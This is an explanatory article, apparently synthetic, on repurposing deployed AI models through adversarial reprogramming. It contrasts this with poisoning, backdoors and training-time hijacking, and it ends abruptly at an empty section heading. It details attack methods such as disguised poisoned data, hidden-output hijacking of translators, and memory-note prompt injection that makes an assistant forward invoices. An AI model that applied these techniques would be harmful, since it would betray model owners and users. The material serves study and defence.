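# Repurposing deployed AI models by exploiting their existing learned behaviour

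## What it means to repurpose a deployed model

Repurposing a deployed AI model means using what it can already compute to perform a task its owner did not intend. Someone can do this by choosing the model's inputs, by reading more from its outputs than the owner intended, or by making small changes that expose an ability the model already has. Computer scientists have made photograph classifiers count squares, and customers have had company chatbots write computer code. Researchers call such uses adversarial reprogramming or model hijacking. They call much the same techniques model reprogramming when the people using them have permission.

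### What training fixes and what use supplies

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network and gradually adjusts the parameters until the outputs are close to the ones the developer wants. In ordinary use, the parameters no longer change, and only the input differs from one use to the next. A model in this state is called a frozen model.

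An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Before it returns the label, it computes a raw score for every label on the list. These scores are the logits. A standard formula, the softmax, turns logits $z_1, \dots, z_n$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_n}}$$

With three labels (cat, dog, horse) and logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, the probabilities are about 66%, 24% and 10%. A user who sees the logits, and not just the answer "cat", learns that this cat looks more like a dog than a horse, which the owner may not have meant to reveal.

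The model's inner layers hold still more information. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, and the numbers an inner layer produces for one input make up a feature vector. In an image classifier, these features capture edges, textures, parts of objects and whole objects. Training keeps whatever helps with the original task, and a feature that helps tell dog breeds apart may also help with a task nobody had planned for.

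Software cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) before a language model processes it. The model computes a logit for every token it knows, and the software uses these to pick a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The text that a user supplies is the prompt. A deployer, the person or company that offers the model to users for a stated purpose, usually places standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's text. For example, the system prompt might be an instruction to answer only questions about train tickets. The system prompt is input that the user normally cannot edit. It does not change the model's parameters, so the ticket assistant still contains a complete general-purpose language model.

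### The general definition

Three researchers at Google Brain gave the idea its founding form. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, imagined an adversary who wants a function computed that the model's developer never considered, perhaps on a different kind of data, and who can convert inputs and outputs but cannot alter the model. The most compact statement comes from Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*. Let $F$ be the task that the model performs and $G$ the new task. Someone repurposes the model by finding an input map $h_{in}$ and an output map $h_{out}$ such that

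$$h_{out}(F(h_{in}(x))) \approx G(x)$$

for new-task inputs $x$, while $F$ stays exactly as it was. The input map turns $x$ into something the model accepts, the model processes it as it would any other input, and the output map translates the result into an answer to the new question.

In the Google Brain experiments, the input map placed a small picture in the middle of a large one, surrounded by a fixed border pattern called an adversarial program. The output map was a list that translated the model's labels into answers for the new task. For example, "ostrich" meant that the small picture contained ten squares. The labels had no connection to the squares, and another set of ten labels would have been equally valid.

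For a chatbot, $F$ takes text and returns text. If $M$ is the underlying language model and $s$ is the system prompt, then $F(x) = M(s, x)$. The user chooses $x$, and $s is included with every request. The input map is the wording, framing or worked examples that the user wraps around a request. The output map may leave the reply unchanged, since it is already readable. Ye, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Reprogrammability*, call this case an identity mapping and describe it as common for models that generate text. If the user needs a particular format, a short rule-based program can extract the needed part of the reply.

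That survey extends the formula to a whole family of methods. The change to the input can be hand-written or learned, and a person can add it to the data, append it or transform the data outright. The change can also be made at the layer that turns tokens into numbers, or at a later one. Prompts and border patterns are then two cases of one scheme. The scheme is a useful way to organize the methods, but it does not explain why a frozen network should be so flexible. Ye and colleagues call a complete theory an open research problem.

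The formula also needs a limit on the two maps, which it does not show. Without one, anyone could "repurpose" any model for any task. The input map could compute $G(x)$ itself and submit a photograph of an ostrich whenever the answer is ten, and the output map could turn "ostrich" back into ten, so the model would contribute nothing. Englert and Lazić accordingly describe the maps in the founding experiments as simple and needing little computation, and Elsayed and colleagues stress that their attacker never has to compute the desired answer for each input and leaves most of the computation to the target network. A claim of repurposing is therefore only as strong as the improvement the model adds over what the maps achieve alone. For classification, the sign ≈ usually stands for the share of new-task inputs classified correctly, which should be compared with the 10% that guessing achieves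 on ten equally common classes.

Repurposing in this strict sense leaves $F$ unchanged, unlike transfer learning, the usual way of reusing a network, in which the developer can change parameters for the new task. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, also changes $F$. It belongs to the subject only where a small change brings out an ability the model already has (elicitation) rather than teaching it a new one.

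The original task is harder to identify for a general language model than for a classifier, which its owner usually offers for the same task it learned in training. A general language model can write poems, code and legal letters because its developer wanted it to. Having the ticket assistant write a poem is an unintended use only because it falls outside the deployer's stated purpose.

### Levels of access

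What a person can do depends heavily on how much of the model they can see. Each level below includes the ones above it.

| Access | What the person gets | Routes it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | One label, or the text of a reply | Prompting a chatbot; running an adversarial program that already exists |
| Logits | A score for every label | Reading a second task from the pattern of scores |
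| Internal features | The feature vectors of inner layers | Reading a second task from richer numbers |
| Weights | Every parameter | Fitting an adversarial program directly; fine-tuning; editing weights |

A model's logits can carry much more information than its answer alone. One label out of 1,000 carries at most about ten bits, and a single answer cannot separate more new-task classes than the model has labels. *SnatchML* (Ghorbel, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2024) used emotion recognisers to identify people. It compared whole vectors of logits or features, and so could distinguish far more people than the models had emotion labels. *SnatchML* calls access to logits "black-box" access, but other writers use the term for any service that hides the model's internals, so a "black-box attack" may not work against a service that returns only labels.

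Preparing the input pattern can also require more access to the model than using it. Elsayed and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the weights, because their fitting procedure relies on gradients, which measure how small changes to the pattern would change the output. After that, the attacker only has to add the pattern to each input and look up what the returned label means for the new task. Anyone with a copy of the model could therefore prepare the pattern on that copy, then use it on a service that runs the same model but returns only answers.

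### Motives and actors

The most obvious motive is free computation. Salem, Backes and Zhang (2021), whose own method tampers with training, point out in *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models* that a hijacker saves the cost of hosting a model. They quote Google's European prices of 11 cents to 2.44 dollars an hour. That is roughly 80 to 1,760 dollars over a 30-day month, which seems a modest reward for building an attack. A company's free chatbot is a more valuable target, because the model behind it costs more to run and the user only has to write prompts. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that an attacker could also make the classifier in an online photo service solve captchas, and so open accounts for sending spam, but they report no such case.

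Other people want output that the provider forbids. They may be willing to pay, but the provider's rules exclude the task, or the model's safety training has taught it to refuse. An input that gets past such training is a jailbreak. Elsayed and colleagues count work that violates a provider's code of ethics as a major danger beyond the theft of computing time.

The remaining motive is to hide one use behind another, or to make the owner take the blame. Salem and colleagues worry about framing, where an attacker uses a public model to provide an illegal service and its owner has to answer for it. This works only if somebody discovers the service and holds the owner responsible instead of the person who sent the inputs. Ghorbel and colleagues add a case in which the owner is the culprit. A company or public authority runs a camera with an emotion recogniser from a trusted vendor, changes neither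 the model nor the video, and secretly uses the model's outputs to track minorities. An operator who only wanted to recognise faces could install a face recogniser, so the disguise is useful only when somebody checks which model is installed and checks nothing else.

These examples involve both outside users and deployers. An outside user sends inputs through the service's normal interface and sees only answers or, at most, logits. A deployer can often see feature vectors and sometimes has the weights. When the deployer is the one repurposing the model, the people to deceive are auditors, regulators or the public.

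In prompt injection, a third party plants text where a model will later process it, and the model follows the planted instructions against the wishes of its deployer or user. The third party may have no account with the service. *SOK* (2025), a review of security risks in AI-assisted software development, includes malicious e-mails and hidden injections among the methods for manipulating applications built on language models. Someone who plants text may never see the model's reply, which puts them below the first level of access. To get a result back, they have to make sending it part of the new task, for instance by having an e-mail assistant forward a message.

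### Parasitic computing and weird machines

Borrowing a system's computation through its inputs is older than any of these attacks. In 2001, researchers at the University of Notre Dame demonstrated what they called parasitic computing. Internet messages carry a checksum, a sum over their contents that lets the receiving server detect damage in transit. The researchers encoded candidate solutions to a logic problem as messages and set the checksum to match only if the solution was correct. Web servers in North America, Europe and Asia discarded the wrong candidates as damaged. They replied to a correct one with an error notice, because the message was not a valid request for a web page, and the researchers could identify the solution from that reply.

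This example has an input map, an unmodified system and an output map. It was also inefficient, because sending and receiving each message used far more computing than the small addition it performed. Elsayed and colleagues describe adversarial reprogramming as a form of parasitic computing that does not depend on communication protocols.

Their other comparison is with "weird machines", a term that Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* traces to a 2009 talk. *Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) uses it for the unexpected computer that a skilled attacker finds inside an ordinary program. The attacker arranges input data so that fragments of the program's own code run in an order its programmers never planned. The crafted input then acts as a program, with those fragments as its instruction set. A working exploit amounts to a constructive proof that the system can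 perform a computation its designers thought impossible. Dartmouth also lists more benign examples, including logic circuits that researchers built out of internet routers.

Many of the exploits that Bratus and colleagues discuss rely on a bug that programmers can fix, such as a routine that copies more data than the memory set aside for it can hold. An image-processing network can be repurposed without such a bug, because it accepts any grid of pixel values in the permitted range. However, a software exploit can give an attacker control of the machine, whereas adversarial reprogramming, as Elsayed and colleagues say, works only within the neural network and gives no access to the host computer. The attacker gets only the model's output, such as labels, scores or text. If the deployer has also connected a language model to tools that send e-mail or run programs, the attacker may be able to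 use those too.

### The same techniques with permission

None of the mathematics above refers to harm. *Model Reprogramming* (Chen, 2022) presents the method as a way to save resources in fields with little data or money, and claims that it outperforms both transfer learning and training from scratch in many applications. Chen is a leading advocate of the approach and co-wrote the survey by Ye and colleagues. The survey adds that the savings arise partly because the number of values to learn depends mainly on the size of the new task's data and hardly at all on the size of the model. Englert and Lazić list uses in medical image classification, molecular toxicity prediction and time series analysis, and mention that other researchers reused networks trained on photographs to classify DNA sequences.

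A hospital researcher who sorts scans with a borrowed image classifier could use the same kinds of input map and label list as a spammer who solves captchas with one. The spammer's use is repurposing because the owner offered the classifier for something else. If a developer publishes a model under a licence that allows every use, almost no task is unintended, however strange the inputs look.

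## How repurposing differs from backdoors and data poisoning

Repurposing starts from a finished model. Attackers who can interfere with training can instead spoil the model, plant a hidden response in it, or plant a whole second task. A planted second task gives the attacker much the same benefit as repurposing, and papers use the word "hijacking" for both.

### Poisoning, backdoors and planted tasks

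Data poisoning means altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves. The attacker mixes malicious examples, often with wrong labels, into the clean data before the owner trains on it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "poisoning" more broadly for any attack during the training stage, and sorts such attacks by their effect. Availability poisoning makes the whole model worse. In one case, researchers filled spam e-mails with long runs of words from legitimate mail, and a spam filter trained on these e-mails blocked more genuine messages. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on only a few chosen inputs.

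A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. NIST credits BadNets, from 2017, as the first backdoor attack by poisoning. Its attacker stamps a small patch onto some training images and gives them all the label of one target class. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, write the stamping as

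$$x' = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot \delta$$

where $x$ is the original image, $\delta$ is the pattern, and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The mask $m$ is 1 where the pattern replaces the image and 0 where the image stays as it was. After training, a stop sign with a small sticker on it might come out as a speed limit sign, while ordinary stop signs still get the right label. *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, a paper on defending neural networks, describes a backdoor as a universal shortcut from any input to one label (*Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019) also notes that an attacker can insert one after training). According to NIST, an attacker who controls the model's parameters or the training code can plant a backdoor too.

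In training-time hijacking, an attacker plants a second task in a model by tampering with its training. Suppose a classifier sorts pictures into ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The attacker adds handwritten digits to its training set, labelling every 0 "airplane", every 1 "automobile" and so on. The trained classifier can then also classify digits. When it labels a digit "automobile", the attacker translates that back into 1.

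Salem and colleagues regard a backdoor as a special case of hijacking in which the new task is to give every triggered input the same label, so $G$ in the general definition is a constant. Computing a constant does not require a neural network, so a backdoor gives the attacker power over the owner's decisions but no useful computation.

| | Data poisoning | Backdoor | Training-time hijacking | Repurposing |
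|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | Before or during training | Usually before or during training, sometimes after it; again when showing the trigger | Before or during training; again at each use | After training, usually after deployment |
| Access needed | Part of the training data | Training data, training code or weights; later, the input | Training data or the whole training process; later, inputs and outputs | Inputs and outputs; for some routes, internal features or weights |
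| Do weights change because of the attacker? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, except where a small change brings out an existing ability |
| Is there a secret trigger? | No | Yes | Not necessarily; the secret may be a disguise for inputs or a code for outputs | No planted trigger, though the attacker may add a pattern of their own |
| What could inspection of data or weights find? | Wrong labels, unusual examples | Stamped examples, a shortcut to one label | New-task examples, signs of a second task | No tampering, though tests may show what else the model can do |

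The last row lists what an inspector could find in principle. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, made poisoned images that look natural and have correct labels, and kept the trigger hidden until they used it. A person checking those images for wrong labels or strange patches would find neither.

### How attackers plant a second task

Crude hijacking is easy to notice, because anyone who looks through the training set will see handwritten digits among the airplanes. Salem and colleagues therefore built a network, the Camouflager, that disguises new-task images as ordinary training pictures. It takes a new-task image $x_h$ and an innocent picture $x_o$, and combines them into a disguised image $x_c$. Its training minimises

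$$\|x_c - x_o\| + \|\mathcal{F}(x_c) - \mathcal{F}(x_h)\|$$

The first term compares pixels, so the result looks like the innocent picture. The second compares feature vectors from a separate public image network $\mathcal{F}$, so the result still resembles the digit in the features a classifier can learn from. The attacker must be able to add examples to the target model's training data but needs no knowledge of the model itself. After the model is deployed, the attacker passes every new digit through the Camouflager before submitting it.

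In the main experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small animal and vehicle pictures, together with 40,000 disguised digits. It classified 99% of disguised test digits correctly and scored 89.2% on its original task, half a percentage point below a clean model. A celebrity-face classifier reached 99.5% on the digits, and its accuracy on the original task rose by 1.2 points. Accuracy on undisguised digits was about 10%, the same as guessing, so an owner who submitted a plain digit would see nothing unusual.

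The method worked less well when the two tasks used similar pictures. When the researchers made the CIFAR-10 classifier sort faces into eight groups by make-up, smile and open mouth, it reached 65.7% accuracy, compared with 80.0% when they added the faces undisguised. Adding a third term to the formula, $-\|\mathcal{F}(x_c) - \mathcal{F}(x_o)\|$, which pushes the features away from those of the innocent picture, raised accuracy to 73.7% but lowered accuracy on the original task by 3.8 points. The 73.7% is less impressive than it looks, because the face groups are very unequal in size and always naming the largest would score more than one in eight. In the reverse case, where a face classifier sorted the CIFAR-10 pictures, the paper gives the accuracy as both 56.8% and 58.6%, against 86.8% without disguise.

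These attacks also need a lot of poisoned data. For the digits, 10,000 images were enough, which was 17% of the training set. The face attack used 40,000, or about 44% of the set by the same calculation. An attacker who supplies nearly half of the training data is in an unusually strong position. The disguised pictures also have visible artefacts, and the new task cannot have more classes than the original one. When each image was sent through the model twice to get around the class limit, accuracy fell below 30%.

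Text is harder to disguise than pictures, because an added word can change the meaning of a sentence, while faint noise in a picture may go unnoticed. In *Two-in-One*, Si, Backes and colleagues (2023) left the input alone and hid the answer in the output. Their attack, Ditto, can make an English-German translator grade film reviews. The attackers split 232 German stopwords (very common words such as articles and prepositions) into a "positive" set and a "negative" set. They get a normal translation of each review from a public service, and a second language model suggests words to replace or insert. The attackers keep the version that scores best on closeness to the normal translation plus the share of words from the correct set, and add it to the training data. After deployment, the attacker submits an ordinary review and adds up the stopwords from each set in the translation, giving rare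 ones extra weight. The set with the higher total gives the grade.

| Original task | New task | Classes | Hijacked model | Model trained for the new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Sentiment of short film reviews | 2 | 84.6% | 94.4% |
| Translation | Sentiment of tweets | 3 | 55.3% | 69.1% |
| Translation | Topic of news articles | 4 | 93.3% | 95.1% |
| Translation | Whether a text answers a question | 2 | 82.3% | 92.0% |
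| Summarisation | Sentiment of short film reviews | 2 | 89.7% | 94.4% |
| Summarisation | Sentiment of long film reviews | 2 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Continuing a text | Sentiment of short film reviews | 2 | 67.5% | 94.4% |

The hijacked translation models translated about as well as a clean one. The hijacking worked least well on models that continue a text. Si and colleagues attribute this to those models' freedom to write almost anything, which leaves fewer of the planted words in their output.

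Ditto needed a much smaller share of poisoned data than the image attack. The film-review task needed 63,450 poisoned examples out of about 4.5 million, or about 1.4%, although the paper prints a figure a hundred times smaller. With a tenth as many poisoned examples, accuracy fell to 52.9%, close to chance. However, the alterations were noticeable. They affected about 55% of the words in the film-review translations, and one altered summary contains the phrase "whom becomes an slave". Si and colleagues answer that text collected from the internet is full of mistakes anyway. That is plausible for millions of sentences that nobody reads, but less so for a collection that professional translators have checked.

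In *CAMH*, He, Chen and colleagues (2024) removed the limit on classes by assuming a more powerful attacker. This attacker trains the whole model, either as a contractor or to offer it on a model marketplace, and can later see its logits. The attacker also trains a small extra layer, kept private, that converts the model's logits into scores for the new task's classes. For example, the public model might have ten outputs for ten digits, which the private layer would convert into scores for 43 kinds of traffic sign. The attacker also adds one fixed noise pattern to every new-task image.

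He and colleagues report the hijacked model's accuracy as a ratio to that of a clean model trained only for the task being tested. A model that read house numbers reached a ratio of 85% on German traffic signs, or about 79% accuracy, since the clean sign classifier scored 92.7%. The model kept 98.6% of its accuracy on house numbers. For a model that read handwritten digits, the ratio on traffic signs was lower but still above 60%. In their tests, the Camouflager method failed almost completely at making a handwritten-digit model read house numbers. They had rebuilt the method from its published description, so the failure may partly reflect their version of it.

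CAMH's noise pattern and private layer serve as an input map and an output map, as in repurposing. The difference should be that the attacker also trains the model's weights on the new task, but the paper is inconsistent about this. In the main text, the attacker adjusts the weights for both tasks, while in the appendix's pseudocode, the attacker adjusts only the noise and the private layer for the new task. Anyone who followed the pseudocode literally would be repurposing a cleanly trained model. The researchers probably did train the weights in their experiments. When they left out both the noise and the layer in one test, a handwritten-digit model still reached a ratio of 92% on house numbers, compared with 95% for the full method. A model trained only on handwritten digits would be unlikely to read house numbers that well.

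A newer attack uses a small synthetic dataset in place of a large poisoned one. In *Osmosis Distillation* (2026), the attacker hides new-task images inside original-task images and condenses the mixture into a few synthetic examples. The victim trains a model on these examples alone, perhaps to save computing time, and the model learns both tasks.

### Would the behaviour exist without the attacker?

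Most of these attacks exploit behaviour that would not exist if the attacker had never interfered with training, whereas repurposing exploits behaviour the model would have anyway. In a BadNets classifier, the patch would have no special effect without the stamped images in the training data. The ticket assistant would be able to write poems even if no attacker had interfered with its training.

For a hijacked classifier, the distinction between repurposing and poisoning can be a matter of degree. A clean classifier might already perform part of the new task, given good input and output maps. The attacker's contribution is then the hijacked model's accuracy on that task minus the best accuracy anyone could get from a clean one.

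Triggers also occur in models that nobody tampered with. Tao and colleagues examined 56 normally trained models from the internet and found 315 "natural backdoors", with at least one in every model. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture caused 93.8% of 50,000 test images to be assigned to the same wrong class. In a model that classified film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" could change the classification of 90% of the test reviews. Tao and colleagues attribute these backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data. Scanners designed to detect planted backdoors found at most 65 of the 315.

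Tao and colleagues define a backdoor by its effect, because an attacker can exploit planted and natural backdoors in the same way. This definition allows a backdoor to be "natural", meaning that nobody planted it. A natural backdoor resembles repurposing in that the behaviour would exist without any attacker, but it doesn't give the model a new task. When the trigger $T$ is applied, the model returns the same answer $c$ for almost every input $x$, so $F(T(x)) = c$. An adversarial program is also one fixed pattern added to every input, but the model's answer changes with the small picture inside the pattern. Repurposing therefore requires both an absence of tampering and answers that vary usefully with the new-task input.

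An attacker can also use a backdoor that someone else planted. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (Sun, Agarwal and Kolter, 2020) describes a way to make new triggers for a poisoned classifier without the original trigger or the training data. The method puts a noise-removing network in front of the classifier and takes the classifier's most common answer over many noisy versions of each image. It then searches for changes to the image that alter this steadier answer. The changed images contain conspicuous patches of colour, often similar to the hidden trigger's colours. A person picks out a patch, or copies its colour, to make a new trigger. The new triggers worked as well as the original or better, while the same procedure did not break clean classifiers. The method applies mainly to patch triggers and relies on a person to spot suspicious regions.

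A stranger who uses someone else's backdoor never touched training, so the behaviour they exploit would exist without them. A better test than whether the behaviour would exist without the attacker is whether it would exist if nobody had tampered with training to create it. By that test, the stranger is exploiting a planted backdoor, whoever planted it. The test depends on the trainer's intentions, which can be hard to establish. In CAMH's marketplace scenario, the attacker is the model's developer, so the buyer has no untampered original to compare the model with.

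Fine-tuning services are harder to classify. Some providers train a private copy of a model on examples that a customer submits. If the examples are harmful, the model may afterwards answer requests it used to refuse. The customer's examples caused that change, but the knowledge in the answers may already have been in the model. The case counts as repurposing only if the training elicited an ability the model already had, which can only be determined by experiment.

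False entries in an assistant's memory are hard to classify as either repurposing or a backdoor. Some assistants save notes about a user and add them to later prompts. If an attacker gets the assistant to save "the user wants all invoices forwarded to this address", the note may affect its behaviour for months. The attack relies on the model's existing readiness to act on text in its prompt, and it leaves the training and weights unchanged. But the specific behaviour exists only because someone planted it, and it persists as a backdoor would. Asking whether the attacker tampered with training does not settle the matter, because that question assumes lasting changes are stored in the weights. It is more useful for an investigator to know where the change is stored, since inspecting the training data will not reveal a false note, and deleting the note removes the instruction without retraining.

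### Adversarial examples and model extraction

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, to make a model give the wrong answer. NIST classifies this as evasion, and describes researchers who made a road sign classifier fail by putting black and white stickers on the signs. It also counts cruder tricks as evasion. In one case, according to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man used wigs to get fake driving licences past a face recognition service as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

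Adversarial examples and adversarial programs are mathematically similar, since both can use gradients to find an input that produces a chosen output. They differ in the purpose of that output. The man with the wigs only needed the system to make a mistake at its own job, whereas the square-counting experiment used the label "ostrich" to mean ten. To show that a classifier can perform a new task, and not just produce one wrong label, someone has to fix the input map and output map in advance, then get correct answers on many new inputs.

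In model extraction, an attacker tries to obtain information about a model, often enough to build a copy. For instance, they can send many inputs to an online classifier and train their own network on its answers. Once they have a good copy, they no longer need the original, whereas someone who repurposes an online model depends on it for every answer and loses the new function if the owner shuts it down. Repurposing also differs from stealing access. A thief who uses somebody else's account to translate letters with a translation model has stolen the service but has not changed the model's task.

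The word "repurposing" has another meaning in research on stolen models. *UniReFP* (2026), a paper on fingerprints that help owners recognise their models, uses it to mean taking the inner layers of a protected vision model and attaching a new output module for another task. Its tests include cases where the thief first deletes 70% of the weights in those layers, or adds noise and retrains afterwards. The thief has their own copy to change freely and aims to reuse what the model learned, but the owner's complaint is about the copying.

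### What clean data and a trusted supplier protect against

Poisoning, backdoors and training-time hijacking all depend on tampering, so owners can reduce the risk by controlling how the model is made. NIST recommends limiting who can change the training data, cleaning it before use, and keeping records that show where it came from and that nobody has altered it. These measures are imperfect. One cleaning method on NIST's list removes any training example that makes the model less accurate. It is suited to catching attacks that damage the model, but it would probably miss many of Salem and colleagues' disguised digits, which barely affected accuracy on the original task and even improved it for the face classifier.

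Cleaning cannot remove an ability that comes from legitimate training. Ghorbel and colleagues designed their attack for models that a trusted supplier has trained securely on clean data. In their surveillance example, the operator can cite the supplier's good reputation as evidence that the system is harmless.

The difference also matters after an owner discovers misuse. If the cause is a planted task, the owner can remove the poisoned examples and retrain the model from scratch. If someone repurposed a clean model, retraining on the same data may force them to adjust their input pattern, but the new model will probably have much the same abilities as the old one.

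## Reprogramming a model through its input

In the first experiments on reprogramming a model through its input, Elsayed and colleagues adjusted only a frame of coloured pixels around each picture from the new task. Most later work on the subject builds on this method.

### How the adversarial program works

The classifiers had learned to label photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 labels. In these experiments, each input image measured 299 by 299 pixels. The pictures for the counting task measured only 36 by 36 and showed between one and ten white squares, placed at random on a grid of 16 positions. Each picture went in the middle of a full-size image and took up about 1.4% of its area. The adversarial program filled the rest:

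$$P = \tanh(W \odot M)$$

Here $W$ is a grid of adjustable numbers, one for each of the three colour values of each pixel. The mask $M$ is 0 in the middle of the image and 1 everywhere else, so multiplying by it sets the middle of $W$ to 0. Since $\tanh(0) = 0$, the pattern leaves the small picture unchanged. The function $\tanh$ also keeps every value between −1 and 1, the range of the classifier's rescaled pixel values. The method would also work without the mask, which Elsayed and colleagues used only to make the program easier to see.

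If $\tilde{X}$ is the small picture on an otherwise empty full-size image, the classifier receives

$$X = \tilde{X} + P$$

Every picture gets the same $P$. For the counting task, the frame contains about 264,000 adjustable numbers.

To stand for the ten possible answers, Elsayed and colleagues took the first ten labels on the ImageNet list.

To find a useful $W$, the attacker needs new-task examples with known answers, and a loss, a number that measures how badly the current frame performs on them:

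$$L(W) = -\log p(\ell(y) \mid X) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

In this formula, $y$ is the correct answer, $\ell(y)$ is the ImageNet label that stands for it, and $p(\ell(y) \mid X)$ is the probability the classifier gives that label for the image $X$. The first term is close to 0 when this probability is close to 100%, and it rises to 0.69 at 50% and 4.6 at 1%. In the second term, $\lVert W \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squares of the numbers in $W$, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how much that sum counts. This term discourages extreme patterns that fit the training examples but fail on new ones.

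Gradient descent then reduces the loss in small steps. At each step, the attacker's software works backwards through the network's layers to calculate how each number in $W$ affects the loss, then adjusts each number slightly to reduce the loss. A developer training the network would use the same calculation to change its weights, but here the weights stay fixed and only $W$ changes.

### Why a linear model is not enough

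A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose its input consists of the data $x$ and the program $\theta$, with weights $v_x$ and $v_\theta$. Its output is

$$v_x \cdot x + v_\theta \cdot \theta$$

The program appears only in the second term. Changing $\theta$ therefore shifts the output by the same amount for every $x$ and leaves the weights on the data unchanged. In a linear classifier with many labels, a frame could make "ostrich" more likely than "goldfish" for every picture, but it could not change which features of the picture count towards "ostrich". Elsayed and colleagues conclude that reprogramming requires a nonlinear model, in which the effect of the data can depend on the program.

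A very small network can show such an interaction. Many neural networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each be 0 or 1, let $s = x_1 + x_2 + \theta$, and let the frozen network compute

$$\text{ReLU}(s) - \text{ReLU}(s - 1)$$

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $s$ when $\theta = 0$ | Output | $s$ when $\theta = -1$ | Output |
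|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With $\theta = 0$, the network computes OR: the output is 1 if at least one input is 1. With $\theta = -1$, it computes AND: the output is 1 only if both are. Consider what happens when $x_2$ is 1. Under the first program, changing $x_1$ makes no difference, whereas under the second it decides the output. In a linear model, changing $x_1$ has the same effect whatever the program is. (A linear score with a cut-off could also switch between OR and AND, but the cut-off is itself a nonlinear step.)

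No value of $\theta$ makes this network output 1 when exactly one input is 1 and output 0 otherwise, because its output never falls as $s$ rises. A program can only select from the functions that the frozen weights allow, and a network this small allows very few. A large image classifier has a huge number of such units. The frame's colours help determine which of them output a positive number, and therefore how later layers process the picture in the middle.

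Even in a large nonlinear network, reprogramming can fail. *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails* examines the reasons, and *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) summarises an analysis that traces success to the size of the average input gradient. The gradient for each new-task example shows how to change the pixels to reduce the loss on that example. Because the same frame has to work for all the examples, it can reduce the loss for most of them when their gradients point in similar directions. Gradients that point in different directions largely cancel out, leaving a small average. According to the analysis, inputs with more dimensions also help, since many small changes can add up to a large effect.

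### Results on image classifiers

Elsayed and colleagues tested six ImageNet classifiers on three new tasks, each with ten possible answers: counting squares, reading handwritten digits from MNIST, and sorting CIFAR-10's small pictures of animals and vehicles. They fitted a separate program for each combination of classifier and task. The table gives accuracy on new images.

| Network | Counting squares | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 pictures |
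|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.93% | 97.53% | 69.11% |
| Inception V4 | 99.99% | 96.46% | 66.83% |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 99.94% | 97.44% | 67.19% |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.63% | 95.34% | 62.10% |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.43% | 96.64% | 63.01% |
| ResNet V2 50 | 99.66% | 94.96% | 58.58% |

Accuracy on the digits used for fitting was about the same as on new digits, so the programs had not simply memorised their examples.

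The CIFAR-10 results are far above chance but modest for networks that already recognise animals and vehicles. Inception V3 labels 78% of ImageNet photographs correctly from 1,000 possible labels, yet the reprogrammed version reached only 69% on CIFAR-10, which has ten. Elsayed and colleagues compare the CIFAR-10 results to those of typical fully connected networks, a simpler design that does not use the layout of an image. They could not tell whether a frame is too limited to express a better program or whether gradient descent failed to find one. Later experiments with untrained networks and scrambled digits address how much the programs depend on what a network has learned.

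One of the attacked classifiers was an Inception V3 network that had undergone adversarial training. This defence adds adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the training data so that small malicious changes no longer alter the model's answer. After reprogramming, the network still reached 97.52% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 97.53% for the ordinary version, a difference of one digit in the standard test set of 10,000.

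Elsayed and colleagues suggest several reasons for this failure. Adversarial training usually covers small changes to an image, whereas a frame can use the whole range of pixel values. The training also uses altered photographs, so its protection may not extend to digits. Finally, the defence targets specific mistakes, while the attacker wants the network to perform a new task. The developer can train the network to keep answering "cat" for an altered photograph of a cat, but a digit inside a coloured frame has no correct ImageNet label to defend. The test covered one defended network and one easy task, so it does not show that every form of adversarial training would be equally ineffective.

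### Small and hidden programs

A wide frame of bright noise would be obvious to anyone who looked at the submitted images, so Elsayed and colleagues tried less conspicuous programs on Inception V3, again with MNIST digits. In one test, they made the program with fewer pixels. In another, they limited how much the program could change any pixel, until it was nearly invisible. Both kinds of program still worked, but with lower accuracy.

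They also hid the whole task inside an ordinary photograph. They scrambled the digit's pixels in the same fixed order every time, so that no digit was recognisable, then scaled down both the digit and the program and added them to one ImageNet picture:

$$X = \text{clip}(X_{\text{photo}} + \alpha \tanh(\text{scrambled digit} + \text{program}))$$

The small number $\alpha$ controls how faint the addition is, and "clip" keeps pixel values within the permitted range. The resulting images looked much like the original photograph, and the network still classified the digits, though less accurately. Someone checking the uploads one at a time might see nothing wrong, but the pattern would be easier to notice across many uploads because every image in the experiment used the same photograph.

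### Programs for text classifiers

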